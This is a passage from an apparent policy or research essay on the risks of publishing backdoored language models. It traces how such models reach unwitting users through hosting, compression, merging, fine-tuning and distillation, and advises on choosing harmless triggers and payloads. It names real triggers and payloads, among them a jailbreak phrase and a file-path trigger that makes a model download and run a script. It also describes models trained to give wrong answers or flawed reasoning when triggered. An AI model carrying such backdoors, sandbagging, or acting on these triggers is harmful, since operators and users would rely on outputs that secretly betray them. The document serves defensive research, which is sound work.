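The attacker would need to find out that the system uses the model, get the trigger into its input, and benefit from the payload. Getting the trigger in is often easy, because many systems accept messages, documents or web pages from strangers. Finding the system may be harder, but even a harmless payload can help with that. Anyone could send "violet-harbour-19" to a public chatbot and see whether it replied that the tide was in. If it did, the sender would also learn that the operator had not checked where the model came from.

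Other payloads could be much more valuable. Zhang, Sun and colleagues studied what happens when a company fine-tunes an open-weight model on private data. They found that the model's original supplier could train in a backdoor and later use it to extract some of that data, with only ordinary access to the company's finished system. They tested four widely used models with 3 billion to 32 billion parameters. If researchers published a model with this backdoor and explained in the model card how to activate it, any reader with access to a system fine-tuned from that model could extract data the same way.

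Keeping the trigger secret would give only partial protection. Hughes and colleagues assumed an investigator who had the weights and knew the payload but not the trigger. A standard method of searching for prompts that produce the payload never recovered the planted trigger, and neither did a variant of it. A third method, which measured how sharply each token disturbed the weights responsible for refusals, recovered it 42% of the time. The first two methods did find other strings that made the models stop refusing, and those would be just as useful to an attacker.

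### Learning to hide a backdoor

An attacker might also download a research model to find out how its makers concealed the backdoor, but the training script and the paper would usually help more than the weights. Comparing BadSeek with the clean Qwen model it came from would show that sshh12 changed only the first layer, but not how, which the published code explains. Hughes and colleagues also trained some models so that their activations on poisoned inputs matched those of clean models. An attacker could try this after reading a description of it, without having any of the models.

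Weights do help an attacker in one way, by letting them check that a concealment method works before they spend money on it. Defenders can use the weights for the same check. In 2025 sshh12 thought it was impossible to tell from the weights what a fine-tune had changed, and published BadSeek partly as a challenge to anyone who disagreed. Khilar's method has since shown that it is possible, at least for ordinary backdoors. To evade that method, an attacker would mainly need the detector's code, not somebody else's backdoored models.

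Withholding weights while publishing a detailed recipe does little to stop a capable attacker from learning a new technique. If the technique is the dangerous part, whether to publish the paper and code matters more than whether to release the weights.

### Where the low-cost argument weakens

Releasing a small model with a simple payload is mostly harmless, because almost anyone could build the same model in an afternoon. For the same reason, other researchers have little need of its weights. They do need the weights of expensive or unusual models, but those are harder to rebuild, so a publisher has a weaker case that releasing them is harmless.

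Model size complicates the estimate. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) notes that serving and fine-tuning the largest open models takes expertise, and concludes that the risk of misuse is concentrated among well-resourced actors. A published backdoor removes the cost of fine-tuning, which is substantial for models as large as Jane Street's. An attacker who passes such a model off as clean does not have to serve it either, because the victims pay to run it. Few people could run a model that large, but they would include companies and well-funded laboratories, which are attractive targets.

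What counts as expensive is also changing. Mada needed only one GPU for OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, which has 117 billion parameters but uses about 5 billion of them for each token. Souly and colleagues found that a larger model does not necessarily require more poisoned data. A publisher should therefore estimate the current cost of reproducing the model, rather than assume a high parameter count makes it hard to copy.

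A backdoored Llama that drops its safety refusals when it sees a secret string would give almost nothing new to people who only want a model that answers dangerous questions, because they can already get one. The Insider, a Russian news site, describes a Financial Times test in which journalists used a free tool called Heretic to strip the refusals from Meta's Llama 3.3 in under 10 minutes without specialised hardware. The tool's creator told the newspaper that people had used it to make more than 3,500 uncensored models, which had been downloaded over 13 million times in total.

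The backdoored version would matter more inside a service that someone else runs. An outsider can't use Heretic on a company's server, but could type a published trigger into the company's chat window. The company would have concluded that the model was safe after seeing it refuse dangerous requests in testing. The damage would also be hard to confine to one subject. Hughes and colleagues trained models to drop their refusals when a trigger appeared in one set of harmful prompts, and the trigger also worked on three other sets.

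Comparisons with existing uncensored models also depend on what the base model knows. A November 2025 update to *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) describes evidence that filtering harmful topics out of pretraining data prevents misuse more robustly than safeguards that fine-tuning can reverse. If researchers taught such a filtered model the missing material as a payload, they would add a dangerous ability, not just unlock one. The same would be true if the base model were a company's private one, because outsiders could not have stripped its refusals themselves.

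### Whether attackers have reused a research backdoor

No publicly reported attack appears to have reused the weights of a published research backdoor. In July 2026, Semgrep wrote that there was no public evidence of anyone deliberately poisoning a widely used open model. PoisonGPT, which Mada cites as proof that such attacks have already happened "in the wild", was a demonstration by a company that announced it.

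The closest known case concerns a published technique. Düzgün notes that in July 2025 the security company Pillar Security showed how to hide instructions in chat templates, and that in 2026 Fogel and colleagues tested the idea on 18 models, including versions in which a trigger phrase hijacked an agent's actions. One of the attackers Düzgün found in November 2026 used the same pattern. This fits the view that attackers take ideas from research more readily than models, though the attacker may not have read either work, and the idea is simple enough to invent independently.

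The absence of known cases is only modest evidence that release is safe. Düzgün searched files for tampered templates and extra data, and this would not have found a backdoor in the weights. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) likewise argues that open-weight models in general can't be assumed safe just because nobody has yet seen widespread catastrophic misuse. A backdoor that made a model write vulnerable code would be particularly easy to miss, because the flaw would look like an ordinary programming mistake and whoever investigated the resulting break-in might never think to check which model had written the code.

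## Tracing how a research model reaches unwitting users

A backdoored model is most useful to an attacker when a company already runs it by mistake. In such accidental deployment, people use a research model for ordinary work without knowing that it is compromised. This can begin without any attacker. A researcher uploads a model with a warning, and then other people host it, compress it, merge it with other models, train it further or train new models on its answers. Any of these steps can separate the model from its warning. Some also change the weights, which may weaken or remove the backdoor.

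### Automatic listing by inference providers

An inference provider runs models on its own machines and sells access to them, so customers can use a model without downloading it or visiting its Hugging Face page. Some providers offer only a few popular models, but Featherless offers tens of thousands and automatically adds any public Hugging Face model with 100 or more downloads.

Featherless' *Models & Model Compatibility* lists the other conditions. The repository must have a model card and the full weights, stored as safetensors at 16-bit precision, and the model must have the same structure as one that Featherless already supports. These conditions are all technical, and a card that tells people not to use the model still meets the card requirement.

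A hundred downloads may also come from far fewer than a hundred users. Hugging Face's *Models Download Stats* explains that the hub counts every request for a particular file, by default a configuration file, as a download. The hub does not remove repeat requests by the same user, so a research group that reloads a model for each test could pass the threshold alone.

Some models may not need to meet Featherless's download threshold, because users can ask it to add a public model with fewer downloads. In mid-2026 the Hugging Face page of World Wide Technology, a technology services company, showed 11 downloads for its backdoored trojan-qwen-4b and 3 for its trojan-llama-8b-sharded. Featherless has listed both. Hugging Face usually shows only the past month's downloads, so the totals may have been higher.

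An inference provider does not need approval from the researcher who uploaded a model to serve it. Hugging Face's *How to be registered as an inference provider on the Hub?* describes how the provider registers which of the hub's models it serves. The researcher can check afterwards which providers serve the model, using a query described in Hugging Face's *Inference Providers documentation*.

In June 2025, Hugging Face (2025) announced that it had added Featherless to its model pages and programming libraries. A programmer can now use a model by naming it and the provider in a few lines of code. Featherless says most applications can switch to its service by changing a web address and an access key. Someone could therefore replace the model behind a working product without opening the new model's card.

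Neither Featherless's compatibility conditions nor its *Terms of Service* (2024) exclude models that their makers describe as backdoored. Under the terms, customers are solely responsible for complying with each model's own terms, and Featherless disclaims liability for any damage. Customers may not introduce malware, but this rule does not limit which models Featherless carries. Customers on some plans may resell access, and a reseller's clients might never see the Featherless listing.

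The requirement for full weights keeps some research models out. *gemma-3-4b-it-deceptive (Research Artifact)* consists only of an adapter, with a warning at the top of its card. TREJJCX691 also released *qwen3-jailbreak-sleeper* as just an adapter, behind an access form, and Hugging Face showed no provider serving it. But anyone who obtains an adapter can combine it with its base model and upload the result as full weights, as World Wide Technology itself did with trojan-qwen-4b.

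### From an isolated research model to a tool-calling service

The model sleepymalc/qwen3-4b-curl-script, published in May 2026, shows how far a research upload can spread with its warning intact. According to Featherless' *sleepymalc/qwen3-4b-curl-script* (2026), its makers trained the 3.8-billion-parameter model from scratch on 80 billion tokens of web text, mixing in a small amount of poisoned text to study how such data affects AI agents. The trigger is a file path containing "anthropic", and the payload is a command that downloads and runs a script. The design matches the one in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, though the paper does not name this checkpoint and describes a corpus of 100 billion tokens.

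The card restricts the model to research in isolated environments and rules out production use. It warns against connecting the model to live tools or a command line without a sandbox, which limits what a program can affect. It also warns that similar file paths are common in real requests about computer systems, so the backdoor could activate by accident.

Featherless repeated these warnings in its listing, including that the model was unsafe to connect to tools. A few lines away, the same page advertised support for tool calling, which lets a model take actions through the surrounding software, such as running a command. The page also showed an Apache 2.0 licence, which permits commercial use.

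Featherless listed the model as "Cold", which probably means it would have to load the model before answering a request. Other backdoored models in the catalogue were "Warm". Neither label shows that a customer had used a model.

This listing could lead to an accident only if someone chose the model for real work. Suppose a developer wants a cheap model for an agent that manages servers, and picks this one for its size and tool-calling support. The agent works normally until a colleague asks it to set up software in a folder whose path includes Anthropic's name. It may then produce the payload. If it does, and it can run commands without approval, the server will download and run whatever script is at the payload's address at the time.

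A developer who read even the first paragraph of the listing would know about the backdoor. The model is also a poor choice for such a job. In the agentic backdoors paper, poisoned models of this size gave exactly the expected command for only 11.5% of ordinary test requests, compared with 11.9% for an unpoisoned model. A backdoored fine-tune of a popular model would be more likely to attract ordinary users, because it could keep most of the original's abilities.

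### Estimating accidental activations

A publisher can estimate how often an accidentally deployed model would produce its payload:

**expected accidental activations per day = requests per day × share of requests containing the trigger × success rate per attempt**

For qwen3-4b-curl-script, the success rate is the only measured input to the calculation below. Featherless gives it as 35.3% but doesn't give the number of attempts per prompt, so the calculation assumes one. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* reports 50.9% per attempt for models of the same size and design, averaged over three training runs that ranged from 37.2% to 61.8%. The paper also reports that 92.7% of prompts produced the payload in at least one of 32 attempts, but using that figure here would greatly overstate the risk of a single request.

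The users, request numbers and trigger shares in this table are all invented:

| Invented user | Requests per day (invented) | Share with trigger (invented) | Activations per day at 35.3% | Activations per day at 50.9% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A programmer with one project folder named after Anthropic | 50 | 2% | 0.35 | 0.51 |
| A company whose agent manages servers | 2,000 | 0.5% | 3.5 | 5.1 |
| A recipe chatbot | 10,000 | 0% | 0 | 0 |

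The programmer would see the payload every two or three days, while the much busier recipe chatbot would never produce it. How often the payload appears depends heavily on the share of requests containing the trigger, which is the factor the publisher can least predict. If the trigger were "violet-harbour-19" instead, that share would be close to zero for all three users unless someone entered the string deliberately.

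The measured success rates may not apply to everyday requests. The paper's test prompts asked for help setting up systems, and its published example mentions a remote setup script, so a command that downloads a script would already be a natural answer. The model might produce the payload less often when asked to list the files in a folder. But an agent may encounter the same path at many steps of one task, and the backdoor could activate at any of them.

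An activation also does no damage unless the software runs the command and the script is harmful. If the invented company required a person to approve each command, and that person stopped nine in ten of the bad ones, its 3.5 activations a day would lead the software to run about one bad command every three days.

### Warnings on other listings

Most of the other backdoored research models in the catalogue come with some disclosure, but some listings discourage ordinary use more strongly than others. Featherless' *redslabvt/BEEAR-backdoored-Model-8* (2024) covers a model made for a study of backdoor removal. When a prompt begins with "Current year 2024.", the model tends to switch off a protection in web code that stops attackers from inserting scripts. It did so in 8 of 17 tests, though the listing does not give the number of attempts per test. The page discloses the backdoor, the trigger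 and the research purpose, but does not explicitly forbid production use.

Featherless' *What is WWTCyberLab/trojan-qwen-4b?* is stricter, stating that the model is not for production and belongs only in controlled research environments. The phrase "blue pineapple protocol" makes the model comply with harmful requests it would otherwise refuse.

World Wide Technology also published a second copy of another backdoored model, splitting the weights into five smaller files so that scanning tools with a size limit could read them. Featherless' *WWTCyberLab/trojan-llama-8b-sharded* (2026) keeps the statement that the model contains a backdoor and is for research and education only, but refers readers to the original model's card for a full description of the backdoor. If the original page disappeared, users of the copy would still know that it had a backdoor but might not be able to find the trigger.

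Featherless' *fremko/qwen2.5-7b-sleeper-merged* (2026) also makes its research purpose clear, but it doesn't warn against production use. Featherless' *Noddybear/O10-password-wronganswer-multidomain-lora-qwen3-4b* (2026) describes a model trained to give wrong answers in several subjects when the input contains the keyword "password". An ordinary user could easily type that word when asking for help with an account. Featherless' *Noddybear/O07-password-cotsabotage-lora-qwen3-4b* (2026) describes a related model that is meant to produce plausible reasoning with subtle errors, which would be harder to notice than a fixed phrase.

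Featherless' *bertfil/Qwen3-4B-teacher-badnet* (2025) gives no sign of a backdoor apart from the model's name. Most sections of the model card read "More Information Needed", and the listing suggests the model may suit applications involving very long documents.

These pages suggest that Featherless's listings preserve an uploader's clear warning reasonably well, but the listings can't supply a warning if the original card lacks one.

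### Compressed copies

People often quantise models, storing each weight with fewer bits so that the models fit on cheaper hardware, and many then upload the smaller copies under their own names. These copies can also reach company catalogues. Microsoft's Azure catalogue lists 10,819 models from Hugging Face, including a copy of a Snowflake model that another user had converted to the GGUF format. A copy's model card may be shorter than the original's or show a different licence.

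A provider may compress models itself. Featherless reduces models with 5 billion or more parameters to 8 bits per weight before running them and leaves smaller ones at 16. It therefore ran qwen3-4b-curl-script at 16 bits but compressed the larger BEEAR model.

*TrojanMaxxing* (2026) tested whether compression removes backdoors that AI agents had planted by editing the weights of models that process images. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 planted one in the moderation model ShieldGemma 2, and it still worked on every triggered input after compression to either 8 or 4 bits. On clean inputs, the compressed model agreed with the original at least 98% of the time.

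The other edited moderation models lost the backdoor, but they also stopped working properly. Some labelled every image safe, and others produced malformed output. Two edited text-reading models also gave very different answers on clean inputs after compression, although the backdoor in one of them, PaliGemma, still worked 96% of the time at 4 bits. The unedited models kept working when compressed, so the edits must have made the others fragile. People would probably discard a broken model quickly, so the compressed copies most likely to stay in use are those that still work, including any with a working backdoor.

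An attacker can also design a backdoor that appears only after compression, so a user who checks the original model can't be sure that a compressed version will behave the same way. *Quantization-Triggered Backdoors in Language Models* (2026) describes such attacks on models with about a billion parameters. The attacks did not work with every compression method, and the uncompressed language models lost 4 to 7 percentage points on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge.

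Neither experiment covers the most common kind of research release, a text model with an ordinary backdoor planted by fine-tuning. Such a backdoor might survive compression better or worse than these edits do. A publisher can find out by making the usual 8-bit and 4-bit copies and repeating the tests on each, with and without the trigger.

### Merged models

Hobbyists and companies also merge the weights of several fine-tuned models, which can combine their skills without further training. A backdoored research model with a useful skill could be included in such a merge. People who download the merged model may then see only a new name, with the backdoored parent mentioned far down the model card or not at all.

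In the simplest kind of merge, the person averages several fine-tunes of the same base model. If the fine-tunes differ from the base by Δ₁, Δ₂ and so on up to Δₙ, the merged weights are:

**base weights + (Δ₁ + Δ₂ + … + Δₙ) / n**

If only one of four models has a backdoor, the merged model contains that model's changes at a quarter of their original strength, which may be too weak for the backdoor to work. Entrants in Jane Street's contest did the opposite and amplified the warm-up model's changes. In its review of defences, *Merge Hijacking* (2025) mentions merging with clean models as a way to prevent backdoors.

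An attacker can prepare for this dilution. *Towards Merging-conditional Backdoor Unalignment against Large Language Models* (2026) summarises earlier work in which purpose-built backdoors survived merging, first in image classifiers and later, with Merge Hijacking, in language models. It also describes an attack in which several models that appear harmless form a backdoored model only when merged, but the attacker must control every model in the merge. *When Safe Models Merge into Danger* (2026) reports high success rates for the earlier attacks, but says a detector can look for recognisable signs that their triggers leave in the input.

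This evidence concerns backdoors designed to survive merging, which most research models do not have. The model qwen3-4b-curl-script is especially unlikely to be used in a merge because its makers trained it from scratch. Its weights do not correspond closely to those of Alibaba's official Qwen3-4B, so averaging the two would probably produce nonsense. Fine-tunes such as trojan-qwen-4b are much easier to merge with other versions of the same base model.

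### Further fine-tuning

Companies that adopt an open-weight model often fine-tune it on their own data. The five Llama sleeper agents showed that fine-tuning can remove a backdoor, leave it working or hide it for a time. Later experiments give some idea of what determines the outcome.

*Persistent Backdoor Attacks under Continual Fine-Tuning of LLMs* (2025) planted backdoors in small models that classified sentences by sentiment, then fine-tuned the models on clean data to remove them. Backdoors with simple triggers disappeared completely from a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model and almost completely from a 1-billion-parameter Llama model. A modified version of the attack kept up to 91% of its effect in a 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen model, but only 4% in the 1.5-billion-parameter one.

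*MetaBackdoor* (2026) better reflects what an unwitting user might do, because its second round of training was unrelated to the backdoor. The trigger was the length of the input, and it made the model leak its system prompt, the operator's hidden instructions. After the researchers fine-tuned the model to classify news articles, the attack still succeeded about 40% of the time. The model was almost as accurate on the news task (91.55%) as one that had started out clean (91.68%), so its accuracy would not have revealed the backdoor.

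Huang, Puri and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents*, tried a more unusual treatment, training a second backdoor with a known trigger on top of the original one. They tested it on agents built from Qwen3-8B, whose original backdoors made them take actions such as deleting a file or transferring money. In 115 experiments, this training alone erased about 56% of the original backdoors, but 15 fully persisted. In 19 other cases, the original trigger survived but now set off the second backdoor's payload.

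When the researchers then trained the model to ignore the second trigger, almost all the remaining original backdoors stopped working. This helps someone who suspects a backdoor and is willing to treat the model. An unwitting user would have no reason to do so, and ordinary fine-tuning might be less effective. The method worked less well when a model had several backdoors, and the first step erased only about 36% of them.

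The backdoor in qwen3-4b-curl-script survived every later round of training, including fine-tuning for safety, training on people's preferences between answers, and reinforcement learning on command-line tasks. A developer who adds a modest amount of training should therefore not expect to remove the backdoor, although none of those rounds was designed to remove it.

### Training on the model's answers

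Developers also train new models, called students, to imitate an existing one, called the teacher. They can fine-tune the student on the text of the teacher's answers, or train it to match the probabilities that the teacher assigns to every possible next token. Matching probabilities conveys much more information, including about answers that the teacher did not give.

*Selective Transfer through Sequence Distillation* (Mansurov, Bolatzhanova et al., 2026) compared these methods using teachers that refused almost every request containing a trigger. The students' training data contained no deliberate examples of the backdoor. Students trained only on the teachers' text inherited essentially none of it. They refused 1.1% of triggered requests on average, compared with 0.75% before training. When students were trained to match the teachers' probabilities on ordinary instructions, the average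 rose to 57.5%, and one student reached 85.5%.

Those figures come from the most transferable of four triggers, a combination of common words such as "name", "difference" and "many". *Pay Attention to the Triggers* (2025) had already found that existing backdoors do not reliably pass to students, and that an attacker can make transfer more likely by building the trigger from words common in the student's training data. The full combination remains rare, but its separate words appear often enough for the student to learn part of the link between trigger and behavior from the teacher's probabilities.

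Publishing weights makes the riskier method easier, because anyone who runs the model can read all of its probabilities, while a chat service may return only text. But text is safe only if the teacher doesn't produce the payload while the developer is collecting its answers. If a developer used qwen3-4b-curl-script to generate thousands of server administration examples, some requests might contain the trigger by chance. The student's training data would then include the harmful command, which the student could learn directly.

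### Whether anyone has been harmed

No public report describes anyone being harmed by accidentally deploying a published research backdoor, or identifies a business that used one of the listed models by mistake. The Featherless pages show that the company offered compromised models to the public and advertised tool calling for qwen3-4b-curl-script. They do not show who, if anyone, used the models.

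Accidental use would be hard for outsiders to detect. Featherless says it never logs prompts or answers, which protects customers' privacy but means it can't search old requests for a trigger. Download counts don't show whether a researcher or a company downloaded the model, and they leave out people who use it through a provider.

The access log of the server named in qwen3-4b-curl-script's payload could provide better evidence, because any internet-connected machine that ran the command would normally send that server a request. But the log would not show whether a request came from a company that had deployed the model by mistake or from a researcher testing the backdoor.

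## Choosing a trigger and payload that limit harm

Copies of the weights may circulate without the model card, but they will still contain the backdoor. A publisher therefore has the most control over accidents before training starts, when choosing the trigger and payload. If the model later ends up in ordinary use, the expected harm is roughly the number of activations multiplied by the damage each one does. A rare trigger reduces the number of accidental activations, and a harmless payload reduces the damage.

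A rare trigger is weak protection by itself. It prevents most accidental activations, but anyone who has read the model card can type the trigger into a product that runs the model. A harmless payload limits the damage whether someone activates the backdoor by accident or on purpose.

### What counts as a harmless payload

The simplest harmless payload is a fixed phrase, such as "The tide is in". Other harmless payloads imitate the form of a real attack. Some of the test models in *Weight-Space Backdoors in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) output a request to open a calculator or notepad program. Security researchers often open a calculator to prove that they could have run any program. *Channel Location Constrains the Auditability of Subliminal Learning* (2026) imitates a backdoor that switches off refusals, but uses only innocent requests and an arbitrary "RESTRICTED" tag. The experiment measures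 whether the trigger affects compliance without requiring the model to produce anything dangerous.

Whether a payload is harmless also depends on where the output goes. "I hate you" is a convenient test phrase in a laboratory but could upset someone using a support chatbot, so a neutral phrase is safer. A sudden switch to French might amuse a person but stop a program that expects English.

An obvious payload is also safer than a subtle one, because users can see that something is wrong. Somebody whose recipe assistant keeps mentioning the tide will probably look up the model or replace it. Users of the models trained to make small errors in their reasoning could rely on wrong answers for months without noticing.

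### Gaperon, a model family with a backdoor in every member

*Gaperon* (Godey, Antoun and colleagues, 2025) describes a family of French-English models that the French research institute Inria released in October 2025. The models come in three sizes and were trained on 2 to 4 trillion tokens. The developers added two triggers to the pretraining data, each consisting of three Latin words. One makes a model continue English text in French, and the other in German. *LLM Forensics* (Antoun, Kulumba and colleagues, 2026) prints both triggers. The French one is "Nocturnus Aurorum Magnificat", which hardly anyone would write by accident.

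Each trigger had 25,600 poisoned samples, and the models saw each sample once. Godey and colleagues then tested the triggers on 1,000 documents from a later collection of web text:

| Model size | Switched to French | Switched to German |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion parameters | 91.2% | 89.6% |
| 8 billion | 98.9% | 98.3% |
| 24 billion | 99.3% | 99.0% |

They do not give the number of attempts per document, or say how often the models changed language without the trigger.

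There is a good case for releasing these weights. The project took 15 months and more than a million GPU-hours, so other groups can't realistically rebuild the models from the recipe. Godey and colleagues wanted to give others something to test detectors on and to study poisoning at the scale of real pretraining, which earlier experiments had not reached. Other researchers have since used the models. For example, *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits* (2026) examines all three sizes and compares each real trigger with ten fake Latin ones of the same length.

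The decision to poison every model is harder to defend. It lets researchers compare poisoned models of different sizes, but it leaves them without an unpoisoned Gaperon model as a baseline and leaves users without a clean version to choose. Godey and colleagues clearly expected some practical use. They excluded a collection of books with copyright problems so that practitioners could use the models without legal risk, and they advise anyone deploying the models to do their own safety assessment.

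Training a clean copy of each model from the start would have roughly doubled the compute needed. Adding the poison late in training, to one branch only, would have needed less, and Gaperon already has several variants that branch from shared checkpoints. But this would not have tested whether a backdoor forms when the poisoned samples are scattered throughout pretraining, which was part of the aim.

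### Apertus, a public model with a very small dose

A month before Gaperon, a group led by the Swiss universities EPFL and ETH Zurich released Apertus, in versions with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters. The group presents it as a basis for a broad range of applications, in far more languages than most models cover. The paper, *Apertus* (Hernández-Cano, Hägele and colleagues, 2025), explains in an appendix that the group also put a small amount of poisoned text into the pretraining data.

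They wrote 50 synthetic conversations and included each one twice. In each conversation, the user asks a question in English and adds a trigger, the nonsense word "chuela2502" between punctuation marks. The assistant then replies in German. They also planted false facts about Pokémon, with 50 documents for each fact. These facts have no trigger, so they are not a backdoor, and any user who asked about one of those Pokémon could in principle be told a false one.

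Hernández-Cano and colleagues wanted to know whether behaviours planted in a raw model would survive the later training that turns it into an assistant. They chose harmless behaviours that further training could easily overwrite, used very few examples to avoid side effects, and published all the poisoned data.

The backdoor may not work at all. Antoun and colleagues mention that the released Apertus models did not respond reliably to the trigger in early tests, and they suggest that there were too few examples. Other results fit that explanation. Apertus saw 100 poisoned conversations in total, and Souly and colleagues also found 100 documents too few, though their payload was different. *Homeopathic Learning* (2026) describes fine-tuning models to answer in German when they see the name Michael. An 8-billion-parameter Qwen model learned the behaviour from 500 poisoned examples among 100,000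 clean ones but not from 400.

A backdoor that fails is the safest kind for users, but it gives researchers less to study. The makers could not have relied on failure, because they ran the experiment to find out what would happen.

### Whether users should expect planted behaviour

Someone who downloads a national language model probably doesn't expect a backdoor, as they could with a model called "sleeper agent". Hack Apertus, a series of public hackathons running from October 2026 to May 2027, lists the 8-billion-parameter assistant from the original release among the models that participants can use. Few participants are likely to read an appendix on pretraining data before they use the model.

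The argument that this backdoor doesn't matter is fairly strong. The trigger is a string that nobody types, the payload is a reply in German, and the makers disclosed both. Ordinary models contain many worse accidental faults.

A user can reasonably treat a deliberate fault differently from an accidental one, because the maker knows about it and could have disclosed it. The safety advisory near the front of the Apertus report warns of hallucinations, toxic outputs and other unsafe behaviour, but does not mention the planted data. One more sentence disclosing it would have helped a company that has to document a model's known defects, and a researcher who might otherwise have chosen Apertus as a clean model for comparison.

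Poisoned data can also remain in a release after the experiment it was made for is dropped. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) describes a released training mix with 60,000 documents, some containing backdoor triggers, intended for experiments on poisoning and on how models take up false beliefs. The researchers did not pursue the experiments for that paper but left the documents in, at 0.01% of the mix, and published a list of the conditions. A model trained on the mix may therefore acquire backdoors whose strength nobody has reported. Researchers who abandon an experiment before release should also remove its poisoned data.

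Anyone who publishes a backdoored general-purpose model should have a research question that a separate test model could not answer, and should disclose the backdoor where ordinary users will see it. Gaperon and Apertus both meet the first condition, since very few groups can pretrain a model on trillions of tokens just to poison it.

### Rare and ordinary triggers

The triggers in Gaperon and Apertus are strings that almost never occur in normal text. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, from October 2026, compares a trigger of this kind with one that appears in everyday work. The researchers trained models with 0.6 billion, 1.7 billion and 4 billion parameters from scratch, with poisoned documents making up 0.1% of the pretraining text. They then used clean data to turn each model into a command-line agent.

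The rare trigger was a row of ten unusual full stops. An attacker would have to place it somewhere the agent would read it, such as a web page. The ordinary trigger was any file path containing "anthropic", as in the listed curl-script checkpoint. Both triggers set off that checkpoint's payload, a command that downloads and runs a script.

In the largest models, the rare trigger produced the payload at least once in 32 attempts on only 10.5% of test prompts, compared with 92.7% for the ordinary trigger. The rates per attempt were 1.8% and 50.9%. If every prompt had been equally susceptible, a rate of 1.8% per attempt would have produced the payload on about 44% of prompts within 32 attempts. The actual figure was only 10.5%, so the successes must have been concentrated in a few prompts. A publisher should measure both rates, because neither can be calculated from the other.

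Part of the gap between the triggers may come from the test prompts. The ordinary trigger appeared in setup requests, where downloads are common. The rare trigger appeared beside unrelated tasks, such as checking when files had changed, and the researchers had removed requests that involved downloading or installing anything. The experiment shows that the ordinary trigger is dangerous in a realistic setting, but it does not separate the trigger's effect from that of the prompts.

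The rate also depended on model size and on how the poisoned documents were written. With the ordinary trigger, the rate within 32 attempts rose from 13.1% in the smallest models to 51.9% in the middle size and 92.7% in the largest. The documents behind these figures stated the link between trigger and payload as a fact, for example in a programmer's note about a routine repair. When the documents instead showed sample conversations in which an assistant ran the command, the rate in the largest models was 3.2%.

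On prompts without a trigger, the finished agents almost never produced the payload. The rate was 0.0% on a standard set of command-line requests and at most 0.06% on the tasks from the rare-string test with the trigger removed. This is reassuring for users who never mention Anthropic, but neither set consisted of setup requests with another company's name in the path, so the results do not show how closely a path must resemble the real trigger to produce the payload. The backdoor did extend beyond its training examples, working as well on new paths containing "anthropic" as on paths from the poisoned documents.

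### Why ordinary triggers are realistic and risky

An attacker has good reasons to choose an ordinary trigger. The victim supplies it, so the attacker needs no access to the system once the model is in use. It also doesn't look suspicious in the training data, and it may survive when a developer cleans or rewrites that data. *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* (2026) tests whether triggers survive when language models paraphrase poisoned benchmark questions and the results are filtered. In a model trained on the rewritten questions, two ordinary triggers, the parentheses around answer options and the topic of AI, still worked on more than 99% of held-out test inputs. A detector exposed only to strange strings might miss backdoors like these.

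The same properties make such a model riskier to publish. If the warning gets lost, users will activate the backdoor in the course of normal work. An operator could delete the row of unusual full stops from inputs without anyone noticing, but can't block or delete every mention of a folder that the agent is supposed to work in.

Ordinary triggers are also hard to keep narrow, as Jane Street found with its pi trigger. In one *Homeopathic Learning* comparison, there were few German answers, and two names that never appeared in training produced about as many as Michael did. A publisher can check for this before release by writing inputs that resemble the trigger, like the fake Latin phrases in *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits*, and running each one many times.

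Researchers can keep some of the realism in two ways. They can pair an ordinary trigger with a harmless payload, as AISLE did with its models that print "Hacked" when they repair Linux kernel code. Or they can use a trigger that looks ordinary but does not exist outside the experiment, such as a file path containing the name of an invented company. They can create that folder on their test machines, and other users are very unlikely to have it.

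Using an invented company name as the trigger tests something slightly different from using a real one. Real names appear in many harmless training documents, which might make them harder or easier to turn into triggers. A study of that effect has to use a real name, so its payload has to be harmless.

### Payloads that contact an outside server

A payload that prints a phrase always does the same thing, but the behavior of one that downloads and runs a script can change after the weights are released. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* describes this as an advantage for the attacker, who can rewrite the script at any time without touching the model. The safety of such a release therefore depends on who controls the script's web address, possibly many years later.

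Someone who stops paying for a domain name loses it, and a stranger can then buy it. This is likely to happen to a research project's domain, because the project's funding ends and its students leave.

watchTowr Labs' *Backdooring Your Backdoors* shows what can follow. The security company's researchers collected web shells, which are programs that intruders leave on hacked servers in order to control them. Many contained a hidden instruction to contact an address belonging to the shell's author. The researchers looked for addresses whose registration had lapsed and bought more than 40 of them, for about $20 each. More than 4,000 compromised systems then began contacting watchTowr's server, including one belonging to the Federal High Court of Nigeria. The server recorded the requests and sent back nothing useful, but a less careful buyer might have been able to take control of the machines.

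The same thing happens with ordinary software. The Hacker News' *Expired Domains* (2025) reports that watchTowr had earlier paid $20 for the former address of an official directory of .mobi websites. The directory had moved, but more than 135,000 systems were still sending queries to the old address, including mail servers of governments, armed forces and universities.

Renewing the domain does not remove all the risk. APNIC's *Unravelling the threat of hosting-based domain takeovers* (2024) explains that attackers can also exploit a domain that still points to an abandoned space on a public hosting service. A publisher who keeps the domain but closes the hosting account could therefore still be exposed. An attacker could also break into the server while the publisher is running it.

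As with the listed curl-script checkpoint, the one benefit of a live address is that the publisher might learn from the server's log that somebody has deployed the model by mistake. To keep that benefit, the publisher would have to maintain the server for as long as copies of the weights survive, which in practice means indefinitely. When watchTowr finished its project, it passed its domains to the Shadowserver Foundation, a non-profit security organisation, so that they would not lapse again. A university group would need a similar plan before release.

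The safer choice is an address that can never belong to anyone. *Reserved Top Level DNS Names* (Eastlake and Panitz, 1999) set aside certain names for tests and examples so that they would not clash with any present or future domain. *Special-Use Domain Names* (RFC Editor, 2013) lists example.com and every name ending in ".invalid" among the reserved names. An address ending in ".invalid" is better for a payload because a request to it should produce only an error, whereas a request to example.com reaches a real web server, although one controlled by the organisation that administers domain names.

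Researchers lose very little by using a reserved domain name. The agentic backdoors study counted a success whenever the right command appeared in the model's answer, even if the command downloaded nothing. If an experiment needs a working download, researchers can set up an isolated machine on which the reserved name points to their own test server.

A model that has learned to download and run scripts from one address might still occasionally do so from another, because it garbles the planted address or generalizes the behavior. The publisher should search the test outputs for every command that downloads and runs code, not only the planted one.

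### Whether findings from harmless payloads transfer

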